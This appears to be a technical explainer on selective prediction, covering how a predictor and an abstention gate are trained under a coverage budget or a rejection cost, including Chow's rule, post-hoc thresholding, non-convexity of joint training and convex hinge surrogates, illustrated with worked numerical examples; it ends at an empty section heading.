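# Training a Predictor and an Abstention Gate Together Under a Coverage Budget

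## Prediction with the option to abstain

Selective prediction is the area of machine learning concerned with models that can abstain on some inputs. Such a model has two parts. The predictor f gives an answer for an input x, such as a class label or a number. The gate g determines whether the model outputs that answer (g(x) = 1) or abstains (g(x) = 0). The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, and much of the literature still calls it classification with a reject option.

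Mail sorting is an everyday example of prediction with the option to abstain. Machines at the US Postal Service read the address on each envelope, and when they can't read one, they send an image of it to an office in Salt Lake City, where a person types it in. The reading software is the predictor, and the test that decides whether to send the image to a person is the gate. At one Utah plant, about 75,000 of roughly three million letters a day go to a person, according to Postal Times' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting*, so the machines handle the other 97.5% themselves. The machines could read fewer than half of addresses in the 1990s and can read about 99% now, according to USPS (2024).

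*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for abstaining. Some inputs are ambiguous, such as a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and more training data would not settle which it is. Others are unlike anything in the training data, such as an address in an alphabet the machine was not trained on. Most of the theory below concerns ambiguous inputs.

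### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a selective model. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs alone. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, write them as

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

where y is the true answer, E is the average over inputs, and ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A model that answers nothing has no selective risk, since the formula then divides by zero. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, leaves the value undefined there and refuses to enter a zero, which would make total silence look like perfection.

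Suppose a machine reads ten envelopes and ranks them from most to least confident. It misreads the third, seventh, eighth and ninth. A gate that answers only the top of the ranking gives these results:

| Envelopes answered | Coverage | Misread among them | Selective risk | Selective risk under a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 9 | 90% | 4 | 44% | 33% |
| 8 | 80% | 3 | 38% | 25% |
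| 7 | 70% | 2 | 29% | 14% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. As expected, risk falls over the whole table as the gate gets stricter, but it does not fall at every step. Dropping the tenth envelope raises the risk because the machine had read that envelope correctly.

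The last column keeps the same predictor but assumes a gate that discards the four misread envelopes before any others. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares selective classifiers with this ideal. If a predictor has accuracy a on all inputs, its accuracy on the accepted inputs can reach 100% up to coverage a, and at most a divided by the coverage beyond that. With a = 0.6 and coverage 0.8, the maximum accuracy is 75%, which gives the 25% error rate in the table. The 13-point gap between 25% and 38% is due to the gate's ranking of the envelopes.

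### A budget or a price

There are two usual ways to turn the trade-off into an optimisation problem. The budget form fixes a minimum coverage b and asks for the lowest selective risk:

minimise selective risk, subject to E[g(x)] ≥ b

The cost form sets no minimum. It charges a rejection cost c for every abstention and adds the charge to the losses:

minimise E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x) + c · (1 − g(x))]

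The cost form has the longer theoretical literature, but it needs a number that people often cannot supply. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that disengages and hands the wheel back, where the right cost is hard to set. The budget form suits cases where the limit is capacity, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) points out. For example, the Salt Lake City office has some 730 employees and receives about 2.3 million address images a day, and a sorting machine that suddenly diverted ten times as many would overwhelm it. Setting a fixed cost would not prevent this, because the rejection rate can still be arbitrarily large, as *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (2020) notes.

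The cost form is often easier to compute, though, so one can solve it for many values of c, record the coverage each produces, and keep the solution that fits the budget. No other model makes fewer errors than a solution found this way without abstaining more, because that model would have had a lower total cost and would have been the solution instead. But this sweep can skip some solutions.

In the ten-envelope example, no abstention penalty c leads to 70% coverage. If each error adds 1 to the loss and each abstention adds c, answering everything gives a loss of 4, abstaining on the bottom three gives 2 + 3c, abstaining on the bottom four gives 1 + 4c, and abstaining on the bottom eight gives 8c. Abstaining on three beats answering everything only if c is below 2/3, and it beats abstaining on four only if c is above 1, so it never has the lowest loss. As c decreases, coverage jumps from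 100% to 60% at c = 3/4 and then to 20% at c = 1/4. For a coverage budget of 70%, the best row has 29% risk, but the only solution from the sweep that meets the budget is to answer everything, with 40% risk.

The trade-off can be plotted with the share of inputs abstained on along the horizontal axis and wrong answers, as a share of all inputs (selective risk times coverage), along the vertical axis. For a given abstention penalty c, points of equal total loss lie on a straight line with slope −c. Minimising the loss means sliding this line down until it just touches the set of achievable points. A straight line can touch the set only on its lower convex hull, the outline of a string pulled tight beneath the points. A solution in a dent above the hull therefore doesn't minimise the loss for any value of c.

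Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, measured how much worse a fixed penalty per abstention can do than a budget. They searched all data sets of seven points with two yes/no features for the one where the penalty does worst. Their models were decision trees with a single question, which could abstain on either branch and pass those inputs to a fallback that was always right. On the worst data set, the trees offered four trade-offs: three errors with no abstentions, two with three, one with four, and none with seven. A budget of three abstentions therefore allows a solution with two errors, but the best solution the penalty can find within that budget makes three. The extra error is one input in seven, or about 14 percentage points. On larger data sets with the same pattern, the loss approaches 25 points. It was much smaller or absent on many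 randomly generated data sets, and Schwartz and colleagues still consider the penalty reasonable when the budget form takes too much computation to solve.

Their example depends on counting errors over all seven inputs, which is the right measure when a fallback handles the inputs the predictor abstains on. Under selective risk, missing the skipped solution would matter little, because it gets two of its four answers wrong, while answering everything gets three of seven wrong. The envelope example fails under either measure.

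### Chow's rule

The dents disappear in one ideal case, where the class probabilities are known. For each input x, let p(k | x) be the chance that the right class is k, and let m(x) be the largest of these chances. Answering k is wrong with probability 1 − p(k | x), so the best answer is the most probable class, at an expected cost of 1 − m(x). Abstaining costs c. In the cost form no constraint ties one input to another, so taking the cheaper option on each input also gives the lowest total. The gate should therefore abstain when 1 − m(x) > c, which is to say when

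m(x) < 1 − c

and at exact equality either choice will do. This is Chow's rule. With c = 0.1 the gate answers only when the top probability reaches 0.9. With two classes the top probability is never below one half, so a rejection cost of one half or more means that the gate never abstains.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, give the rule with a general cutoff t, here 1 − c, and write the rejection rate and the error rate as functions of t. Their two formulas explain why a fixed penalty c per abstention works in the ideal case. When t rises slightly, the gate also abstains on inputs whose top probability is almost exactly t. Each of those had a chance 1 − t of being wrong, so each extra abstention removes 1 − t errors on average. The curve of errors against abstentions therefore has steepness 1 − t, which equals c. As abstentions grow,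 t rises and 1 − t shrinks, so the curve flattens steadily without dents, and every point on it is optimal for some penalty. It also follows that the rejection rates at different cutoffs determine the error rate without any labels, a result that Chow published in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The argument fails for the envelopes because the machine's confidence ranked them badly, and for the seven-point trees because a single question cannot express the ideal gate.

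A coverage budget b does not specify c, but the gate still ranks inputs by their top probability, m(x). The cutoff is the (1 − b) quantile of m(x), which leaves a share b of inputs above it. For a coverage budget of 70%, the gate abstains on everything below the 30th percentile. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove this for general losses, with expected loss in place of 1 − m(x). They also find the same kind of solution for the reverse problem, which caps selective risk and maximises coverage. If many inputs share exactly the cutoff value, the gate has to answer a random fraction of them to meet the budget exactly.

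Shekhar and colleagues stress that the cutoff 1 − c is known in advance, whereas the quantile cutoff depends on the distribution of inputs and must be estimated from data. Unlabelled data is enough for this estimate.

Franc and colleagues prove that the optimal predictor gives the most probable class on every input, whatever the coverage budget or the penalty for abstaining. When the class probabilities are known, the predictor and gate therefore don't need to be trained together, because the best predictor for all inputs is also the best for any subset of them. Any argument for joint training has to assume a predictor that falls short of this optimum, because the model is too simple or there is too little data.

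Sending the inputs that the gate rejects to a fallback, either a more expensive model or a person, has the same structure as abstaining with a penalty c. The only difference is that the fallback can also be wrong, so the gate should compare 1 − m(x) with c plus the fallback's chance of error on that input.

### Thresholding a trained predictor

The true class probabilities are unknown, so the usual approach is to use a trained model's estimates instead. Post-hoc thresholding means training a predictor on all inputs in the ordinary way, then abstaining wherever its confidence falls below a cutoff. For neural network classifiers, the common confidence score is softmax response. The network's last layer produces one raw score z per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one by dividing each class's exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. Softmax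 response is the largest of these numbers. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the softmax response is 0.67, and Chow's rule with c = 0.1 would have the gate abstain.

Those numbers need not be accurate probabilities for a budget to work. A quantile cutoff uses only how the score ranks inputs, as Geifman and El-Yaniv observed in 2017. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that calibration, which adjusts confidence scores to match observed accuracy, does little for a selective model when it only stretches or compresses the scale. The ranking hardly changes, so the gate accepts much the same inputs as before.

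This simple method performs well. In the 2017 experiments, a standard image network reached about 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a cutoff chosen to keep the error rate under 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, using softmax response to choose which 60% of images to answer gave a 10% error rate. A rival score called MC-dropout, which measures how much the network's output varies over repeated runs with random parts switched off, gave more than 20% at the same coverage.

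A cutoff chosen on the training data can miss the target coverage. In the 2019 *SelectiveNet* experiments, a softmax-response cutoff meant to cover 80% of CIFAR-10 images covered 68% of the test set, presumably because networks are more confident about images they have trained on. *SelectiveNet* corrects this by taking the percentile from a separate set of n unlabelled inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is then within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the target. For 5,000 inputs and 95% confidence, this is about two percentage points.

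Most work on abstaining neural networks adds the gate after training. This was true of the majority of the 76 papers that Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) still describes the top class probability as the standard baseline.

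Post-hoc thresholding leaves the predictor unchanged, even though the predictor has used part of its capacity on inputs that the gate will reject. Joint training fits the predictor and gate to one objective, so a predictor with limited capacity can neglect the inputs it won't have to answer and do better on the rest. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv thought it reasonable to assume that only a pair trained together could reach the best performance, and they presented thresholding as a first step. Joint training takes considerable extra effort because the gate multiplies the predictor's loss in the joint objective, and how often that effort is worthwhile is a separate question.

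## Why the joint problem is non-convex

Most training methods start from some setting of a model's parameters and change it in small steps that lower the objective. Whether this leads to the best setting depends on the objective's shape. A function F is convex if, for any two points u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

F(t·u + (1 − t)·v) ≤ t·F(u) + (1 − t)·F(v)

The left side is the function's value at a point between u and v, and the right side is the height at that point of the straight line joining the graph's points at u and v. The graph of a convex function therefore never rises above such a line. If a point on a convex function has no lower point nearby, then there is no lower point anywhere, because the straight path towards one would have to descend from its first step. A non-convex function can have several valleys, like an egg carton, and a method that only moves downhill stops in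 whichever one it reaches.

A non-convex training objective makes solutions hard to find, whether training uses a fixed rejection cost or a coverage budget. This is separate from the problem of dents in the trade-off curve, which only make some solutions unreachable with a fixed rejection cost.

### Gate times loss

The product of two variables, x·y, is convex in each variable alone but not in both together. When y is fixed at 3, the product is 3x, a straight line, which is convex. The same holds when x is fixed. But the product is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.25 at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). A convex function that is 0 at both points could not exceed 0 at the midpoint. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) uses this product to distinguish marginal convexity, which concerns each variable separately, from joint convexity.

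The same conclusion follows from the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives. The Hessian of x·y has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, so its eigenvalues, which give the curvature along the function's principal directions, are +1 and −1. The product equals x² along the line x = y, where it curves upward, and −x² along x = −y, where it curves downward. The Hessian of a smooth convex function has no negative eigenvalues at any point, so x·y is not convex.

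Joint training multiplies a gate by a loss that depends on the predictor. For one input with label y, a predictor that outputs the number θ, and squared loss, the objective is

g · (θ − y)²

The objective is an upward parabola in θ when g is fixed and a straight line in g when θ is fixed, but it is not convex in the two together. Its second derivatives are 2g in θ, 0 in g, and 2(θ − y) for the mixed term, so the determinant of the Hessian is −4(θ − y)². The determinant is the product of the two eigenvalues, so one of them is negative wherever θ ≠ y. Changing the loss doesn't fix this, because for any smooth loss the determinant is minus the square of the loss's slope in θ.

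### Six inputs and a constant predictor

Suppose that a training set has six inputs with labels 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4. The predictor outputs the same number θ for all of them, the loss is squared error, and the coverage budget is one half. Each input has its own gate, which can take any value from 0 to 1 and gives the probability of answering. The gates must add up to three, so the problem is to

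minimise (1/3) · Σ gᵢ · (θ − yᵢ)², subject to Σ gᵢ = 3

One solution answers the first three inputs with θ = 0 and makes no error. Another answers the last three with θ = 1, their mean, and has squared errors of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.08. The midpoint between these two solutions has θ = 0.5 and every gate at 0.5:

| Solution | θ | Gates | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the first three | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
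| Answer the last three | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.08 |
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 0.5 for all six | 0.29 |

At the midpoint, the six squared errors add up to 1.74. The gates halve this to 0.87, and dividing by three gives an objective value of 0.29. If the objective were convex, this value could be no higher than the average of the values at the two solutions, which is 0.04. It is about seven times that, so the objective is not convex. Each solution pairs a specialised predictor with a gate that selects the inputs it suits. Averaging the solutions gives a compromise predictor and a gate that partly accepts every input.

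Joint training can lower the risk substantially here. Ordinary training on all six inputs sets θ to their mean, 0.5. The best gate added afterwards accepts both 0.8s and one of the 0s, for a selective risk of 0.143, whereas the best predictor-gate pair has a risk of 0.

### Alternating minimisation

Since the objective is easy to minimise over θ alone or over the gates alone, an obvious method is alternating minimisation. It finds the best gate for a fixed predictor, then the best predictor for that gate, and repeats until neither changes. In the six-input problem, the best gate for a given θ answers the three inputs with the smallest squared errors, and the best θ for a given gate is the mean label of the answered inputs.

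The full-data fit, θ = 0.5, is a natural starting point. The gate accepts both 0.8s and one of the three 0s, which are tied, so it doesn't matter which one. The mean of 0, 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.533, so θ moves there. The squared errors are now 0.071 for each 0.8, 0.284 for each 0 and 0.751 for the 1.4. The gate therefore accepts the same three inputs, and the procedure stops with a selective risk of 0.142, about 0.001 lower than that of the separately trained pair.

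Other starting points lead elsewhere:

| Starting θ | Labels answered | Final θ | Final selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.7 | 0, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.142 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.8, 0.8, 1.4 | 1 | 0.08 |

The full-data fit happens to lie in the range of starting values that leads to the worst of the three results. In each final pair, the gate is best for the predictor and the predictor is best for the gate. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* calls such a pair a bistable point, and the range of starting values that leads to it the point's region of attraction. The best overall solution is always a bistable point, but other bistable points can be worse.

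A problem is biconvex if it is convex in each of two groups of variables while the other group stays fixed. According to *Disciplined Biconvex Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2025), alternately optimizing each group never increases the objective, and if the sequence of solutions converges, it converges to a partially optimal point, where changing either group alone brings no improvement. Such a point may not be a local minimum. The product x·y is partially optimal at (0, 0) because changing only x or only y leaves it at 0, but any step along x = −y lowers it. Zhu and Boedecker still describe alternation as the most popular approach to biconvex problems and say that it works quite well in practice.

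The stopping point θ = 0.533 is a true local minimum. For any θ between 0.4 and 0.7, the best gate accepts the same three labels, whose mean is 0.533. Changing the predictor and gate together in small steps would therefore get stuck there too.

The six-input problem is known in statistics as least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984 for data with corrupted points. It fits a regression to the subset of the data with the smallest squared errors, in order to exclude the corrupted points. Its most popular algorithm, FAST-LTS, is the alternation just described. Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026) note in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* that FAST-LTS does well when the signal is strong relative to the noise but can produce poor solutions on harder data.

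An exact search is feasible when the predictor has few parameters. In the six-input problem, the best gate changes only at θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.7, so we can find the best θ in each of the three intervals and keep the best result. Meng and colleagues use the same idea for regressions with several coefficients, in a version that charges a fixed penalty for each omitted point. They divide the space of coefficients into regions within which the choice of omitted points stays the same. The number of regions grows roughly as the number of data points raised to the number of coefficients, but their algorithm rules out most regions without searching them. On synthetic data with 5,000 points and 20 features, it came within 1% of the optimum in a minute, which no competing method managed in an hour. This is a large advance on earlier exact solvers, which handled about 100 points and 10 features, but neural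 networks are still far larger.

### When the predictor can fit each group

The trouble in the example comes from asking one number to serve all six inputs. Suppose instead that the first three inputs are of one kind and the last three of another, and that the model can tell the kinds apart but not the inputs within a kind. The predictor now has two values, θ₁ and θ₂, and the gate has two values, g₁ and g₂, which add up to 1 at half coverage. The selective risk becomes

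g₁ · θ₁² + g₂ · ((θ₂ − 1)² + 0.08)

where 0.08 is the variance of the labels 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4, which no single prediction can remove. Whatever the gates are, θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1 are the best values, and an ordinary fit to all the data finds both. That leaves 0.08 · g₂, which is lowest when the gate rejects the second kind. Training the predictor first and the gate afterwards therefore reaches the joint optimum.

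The change in the gate does not explain this, because with the same two gates but a single θ, the best θ equals g₂ and so still depends on the gate. But the predictor needs to make every distinction that the gate makes. For example, if the gate could separate the 1.4 from the two 0.8s and the predictor could not, the best θ₂ would be 0.8 when the gate answered only the 0.8s and 1 when it answered all three.

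In *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove that under squared loss, the conditional mean minimises the joint objective for every gate, provided it is among the available predictors. The conditional mean gives the average label for each input x.

A flexible predictor removes the conflict between the two parts, but training them together can still stop at a poor solution. In the example with two kinds of input, suppose θ₁ starts at 2 and θ₂ at 1. The average squared errors are 4 and 0.08, so the gate answers only the second kind. The first kind then has a weight of zero in the objective, so θ₁ stays at 2. Training stops at a risk of 0.08, although the same model could reach 0.

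Li and colleagues prove that such traps exist for the cost form even when the predictor and the gate can be any functions. Squared error is the sum of variance and squared bias. The variance is noise in the labels, which no predictor can remove. The squared bias is the squared distance between the prediction and the average label, which training can remove. The gate depends only on the sum, so it rejects inputs that the predictor has not learned yet, which prevents the predictor from learning them. Fitting the predictor to all inputs first avoids this.

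In the extreme case, the gate can learn to reject every input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens in a neural network trained with a fixed penalty for each rejection. Early in training, the predictor's errors far exceed the penalty, so the gate quickly learns to reject everything. Because the gate's output multiplies the predictor's gradient, which training uses to adjust the predictor, that gradient then vanishes. The paper's remedy, Slow-Start, trains the predictor alone before training both. In an experiment on estimating people's ages from photographs, the predictor trained alone for the first 40 of 100 passes through the data. A coverage budget rules out rejecting everything, but the gate can still reject a share of the inputs too early.

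### Four sources of difficulty

The six-input problem isolates the product by using a smooth loss, fixed coverage and a separate gate for each input. In a realistic selective classifier, the 0-1 loss, the division by coverage and the all-or-nothing gate add to the difficulty.

**The 0-1 loss.** Counting errors gives each answer a loss of 0 or 1. A small change to a classifier usually alters none of its answers, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the classifier next. Ordinary classifiers without a gate have the same problem, and the standard solution is to minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother substitute for the error count. *Who Should Predict?* (2023), which studies classifiers that hand some inputs to people, likewise treats the 0-1 loss as a problem separate from the joint search for a predictor and a gate. Fixing the predictor removes this difficulty, because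 its errors on the training inputs are then known.

**The product.** A convex surrogate for the predictor's loss leaves the product in place, as the squared loss in the six-input problem shows. Eliminating the gate by algebra doesn't work either. In the cost form, a gate that is free to treat each input separately answers whenever the loss is below the cost c, so each input contributes

min(ℓ, c)

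This capped loss follows the original loss until it reaches c, then stays flat. With a label of 0, squared loss and c = 0.25, it is 0 at θ = 0 and 0.25 at θ = 1. A convex function with those values could be at most 0.125 at θ = 0.5, but the capped loss is 0.25 there. Meng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both derive a non-convex capped loss of this kind.

De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, describe the same dependence as a choice among subsets. Each choice of which training examples to give to people has its own best regression for the rest, but training must also determine that choice. They show that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. If the predictor is fixed, each loss is a constant, so its product with the gate is linear in the gate.

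**The division by coverage.** Selective risk is a ratio, and ratios are generally not convex. This is the easiest difficulty to remove. If gates can be fractional, multiplying them all by the same factor changes the total loss and the coverage in proportion and leaves the selective risk as it was. Any solution with more coverage than the budget b requires can therefore be scaled down to exactly b, and the denominator becomes a constant. A limit r on selective risk is no harder, because

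E[ℓ · g] / E[g] ≤ r is the same condition as E[(ℓ − r) · g] ≤ 0

and the second version is linear in the gate when the predictor is fixed. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses this step in a proof and also replaces a ratio in the objective with a linear function that has the same minimiser. When the predictor can still change, the loss and the gate remain multiplied together inside the average.

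**The all-or-nothing gate.** If the gate must be 0 or 1, training requires choosing which subset of inputs to answer. There are 20 ways to answer three inputs out of six, and about 10²⁹ ways to answer 50 out of 100. For a fixed predictor, if each input has its own gate, the best subset is easy to find by sorting the inputs by loss and answering those with the lowest. But a gate that has to work on new inputs must be a function of x, such as a weighted sum of features with a cutoff at zero, and it can't be set separately for each training input. Fitting this function resembles training a classifier to identify the inputs worth answering, and the cutoff gives the objective flat stretches like those of the 0-1 loss.

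Fixing the predictor does not remove this difficulty. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) finds that the resulting loss is NP-hard to optimise and minimises a convex surrogate instead. Post-hoc thresholding avoids the problem because its gate has only one parameter, the cutoff.

Cheng and colleagues replace the gate's sudden step with a standard classification loss, so that small changes to the gate affect the objective, but the objective is still a product of this smoother factor and the squared error. They prove that the best solution of the new objective is also the best solution of the original problem. Li and colleagues reply that the proof needs a predictor class that contains the conditional mean, and that the non-convexity can lead to much worse solutions, unlike the benign kind familiar from neural networks. The two-kinds example supports the second point, because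 training stopped short of the best solution even though it was available.

### How earlier methods handled the product

Gangrade, Acar and Saligrama (2020), in *Budget Learning via Bracketing*, consider a phone or sensor with a small predictor and a gate that sends difficult inputs to a large model in the cloud. They classify earlier attempts at joint training by what each does about the product:

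- *SelectiveNet* ignores the non-convexity and runs stochastic gradient descent, which takes small downhill steps on random batches of data.
- Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri replace the product with the average of its two factors, which is never smaller when both lie between 0 and 1, and then minimise a convex bound on that.
- Nan and Saligrama add an auxiliary variable that separates the gate from the predictor, and alternate between the parts with a penalty for disagreement between the variable and the gate.
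- Gangrade and colleagues themselves avoid the product by bracketing, which trains one function to stay below the cloud model's output and another to stay above it, and answers locally where the two agree.

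## Replacing the loss with a convex upper bound

When an objective has many local minima, one option is to minimise a convex upper bound on it instead, since any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The bound is never below the true loss, so a low value of the bound guarantees a low true loss. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) constructs such a bound for two-class problems with a fixed rejection cost c. Minimising it trains the predictor and the gate together, and a standard solver finds the global minimum.

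### Why the gate needs its own function

With two classes, the labels are usually +1 and −1. The predictor outputs a number f(x), whose sign is the predicted label and whose absolute value |f(x)| serves as the confidence. Earlier convex methods trained f alone and abstained wherever |f(x)| was at most some cutoff γ. A linear f is close to zero only near the point where it changes sign, so this gate can only reject a band around that point.

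Cortes and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the band is in the wrong place, and their second paper, *Boosting with Abstention* (2016), draws it more fully. The numbers here are added to their example. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Below 4, each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. From 4 to 7 every label is +1, and above 7 every label is −1. The best linear predictor is f(x) = 7 − x. With c = 0.25, the gate should reject everything below 4, for a loss of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

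No cutoff on |7 − x| produces that gate. The confidence is between 3 and 7 where the labels are random and never exceeds 3 elsewhere, so any cutoff rejects the predictable inputs first. The best choice is to answer everything, for a loss of 0.2. Choosing a different line to suit the cutoff helps only a little. With f(x) = 3.5 − x and γ = 3.5, the gate rejects everything up to 7 and the loss is 0.175. A gate with its own linear function, r(x) = x − 4, has a loss of 0.1.

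This doesn't contradict Chow's rule, which uses the true class probabilities. A predictor flexible enough to estimate them would have low confidence below 4.

### From a product to a hinge

The gate in *Learning with Rejection* outputs a score r(x) and answers when r(x) > 0. Write 1[·] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The answer is wrong when y·f ≤ 0, so the loss on one input is

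L = 1[y·f ≤ 0] · 1[r > 0] + c · 1[r ≤ 0]

The first term contains the troublesome product. Cortes and colleagues remove it in four steps.

1. At most one of the two terms is ever above zero, so their sum equals their maximum: L = max(1[y·f ≤ 0] · 1[r > 0], c · 1[r ≤ 0]).
2. The product is 1 only when y·f ≤ 0 and −r < 0. In that case the larger of y·f and −r is not positive either, so the product is at most 1[max(y·f, −r) ≤ 0].
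3. The average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one. If the larger one is not positive, neither is the average, so 1[(y·f − r)/2 ≤ 0] is at least as big again.
4. The hinge function max(0, 1 − u) is at least 1 when u ≤ 0 and never negative, so it lies on or above 1[u ≤ 0]. It replaces both remaining indicators, after positive constants α and β have rescaled what is inside them.

The result is the Max Hinge loss:

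max(1 + (α/2)(r − y·f), c(1 − βr), 0)

Adding the two hinges, where Max Hinge takes the larger, gives the Plus Hinge loss:

max(1 + (α/2)(r − y·f), 0) + max(c(1 − βr), 0)

Both bounds are convex in f and r together, because sums and maxima of linear functions are convex. The third step makes this possible by averaging the two scores inside a single indicator, so that f and r are added rather than multiplied.

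It also makes the bound loose. The average is negative whenever r exceeds y·f, even if the answer is right. With c = 0.25, α = 1 and β = 2, the losses at four points are:

| Case | y·f | r | True loss | Max Hinge | Plus Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Right answer, gate score above predictor score | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

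Max Hinge assigns the last row more than twice the loss it assigns an abstention, although the model made no mistake. Plus Hinge is never below Max Hinge, and Cortes and colleagues found that it did slightly worse on average.

For training, they make f and r linear in two sets of features that need not be the same. If the gate's features include squares and products of the inputs, for instance, it can reject an ellipse-shaped region. With w and u as the weights of f and r, each training example i gets an extra variable ξᵢ, and the problem is to

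minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (λ′/2)‖u‖² + Σ ξᵢ

subject to ξᵢ ≥ 1 + (α/2)(r(xᵢ) − yᵢ·f(xᵢ)), ξᵢ ≥ c(1 − βr(xᵢ)) and ξᵢ ≥ 0

At the solution, each ξᵢ equals the Max Hinge loss on its example. The first two terms of the objective keep the weights small to limit overfitting. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, this is a quadratic program, like training a support vector machine. The starting point doesn't matter, unlike in the six-input problem.

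### What the guarantees cover

Minimising Max Hinge is of little use unless its minimum is also a good solution to the original problem, so Cortes and colleagues check whether it is. They first show that the loss is calibrated when α = 1 and β = 1/(1 − 2c), which means that the functions f and r that minimise the expected surrogate loss give the same answers and abstentions as Chow's rule. This sense of calibration is unrelated to adjusting confidence scores.

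The reason is visible in the first three rows of the table, where Max Hinge is exactly 2.5 times the true loss. Let p be the chance that the label is +1. Cortes and colleagues show that for any p, one of three outputs minimises the expected Max Hinge loss:

| Output | f | r | Expected Max Hinge at c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer +1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 × (1 − p) |
| Answer −1 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 × p |
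| Abstain | 0 | −0.75 | 2.5 × 0.25 |

The common factor, 3 − 2c in general, doesn't affect which option has the lowest expected loss. At p = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.25 for answering +1 and 0.625 for abstaining, so the model answers. At p = 0.6, the expected loss of answering rises to 1, so the model abstains.

Calibration concerns the exact minimum, which training on a finite sample never reaches. The second result covers near misses. If the expected Max Hinge loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, then the true loss is within

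ε / ((1 − c)(1 − 2c))

of its own lowest value. The multiplier is about 1.2 at c = 0.05, 2.7 at c = 0.25 and 18 at c = 0.45, so the guarantee weakens as the rejection cost approaches one half.

Both results concern the minimum over all functions, the only setting in which Chow's rule makes joint training unnecessary. Neither result covers the linear example above, which motivated the method.

A small example shows what can go wrong with restricted functions. Suppose that 40% of inputs are of a kind whose label is always +1, and the labels of the other 60% are coin flips. The gate can tell the kinds apart, but the predictor must give every input the same score. With c = 0.25, the best pair predicts +1 and abstains on the coin flips. Max Hinge prefers another solution:

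| Solution | f | r on the first kind | r on the coin flips | True loss | Max Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the first kind only | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

No other setting of the three scores brings Max Hinge below 0.625, so the solver returns a gate that rejects every input. The loss for abstaining should not depend on the predictor's answer. Under Max Hinge, it is 0.625 when the predictor's score is 0 and 1.25 when the score is 2.5 and the label is a coin flip, so a confident predictor raises the loss even on inputs that the gate rejects. Training in two steps does better here. Ordinary training produces a predictor that answers +1, since 70% of all labels are +1, and a gate fitted afterwards to the predictor's errors rejects the inputs whose labels are coin flips.

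Cortes and colleagues prove two results about restricted functions. One is a generalisation bound. With high probability, the true loss on new data is at most the average Max Hinge loss on the training data, plus terms that grow with the complexity of the two function classes and shrink with the sample size. This bound can be too loose to help. In the example, it is at least 0.625, while abstaining on everything gives a loss of 0.25.

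The other result is realizable consistency. If some available pair of predictor and gate answers every input correctly, and the scores can be scaled up freely, then minimizing the surrogate loss also brings the true loss to zero. This holds for linear functions and other limited classes, but only on data that give no reason to abstain. Neither result guarantees that the method finds the best pair when the functions are limited and the labels are noisy, which is when a separate gate matters most.

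### Seven data sets

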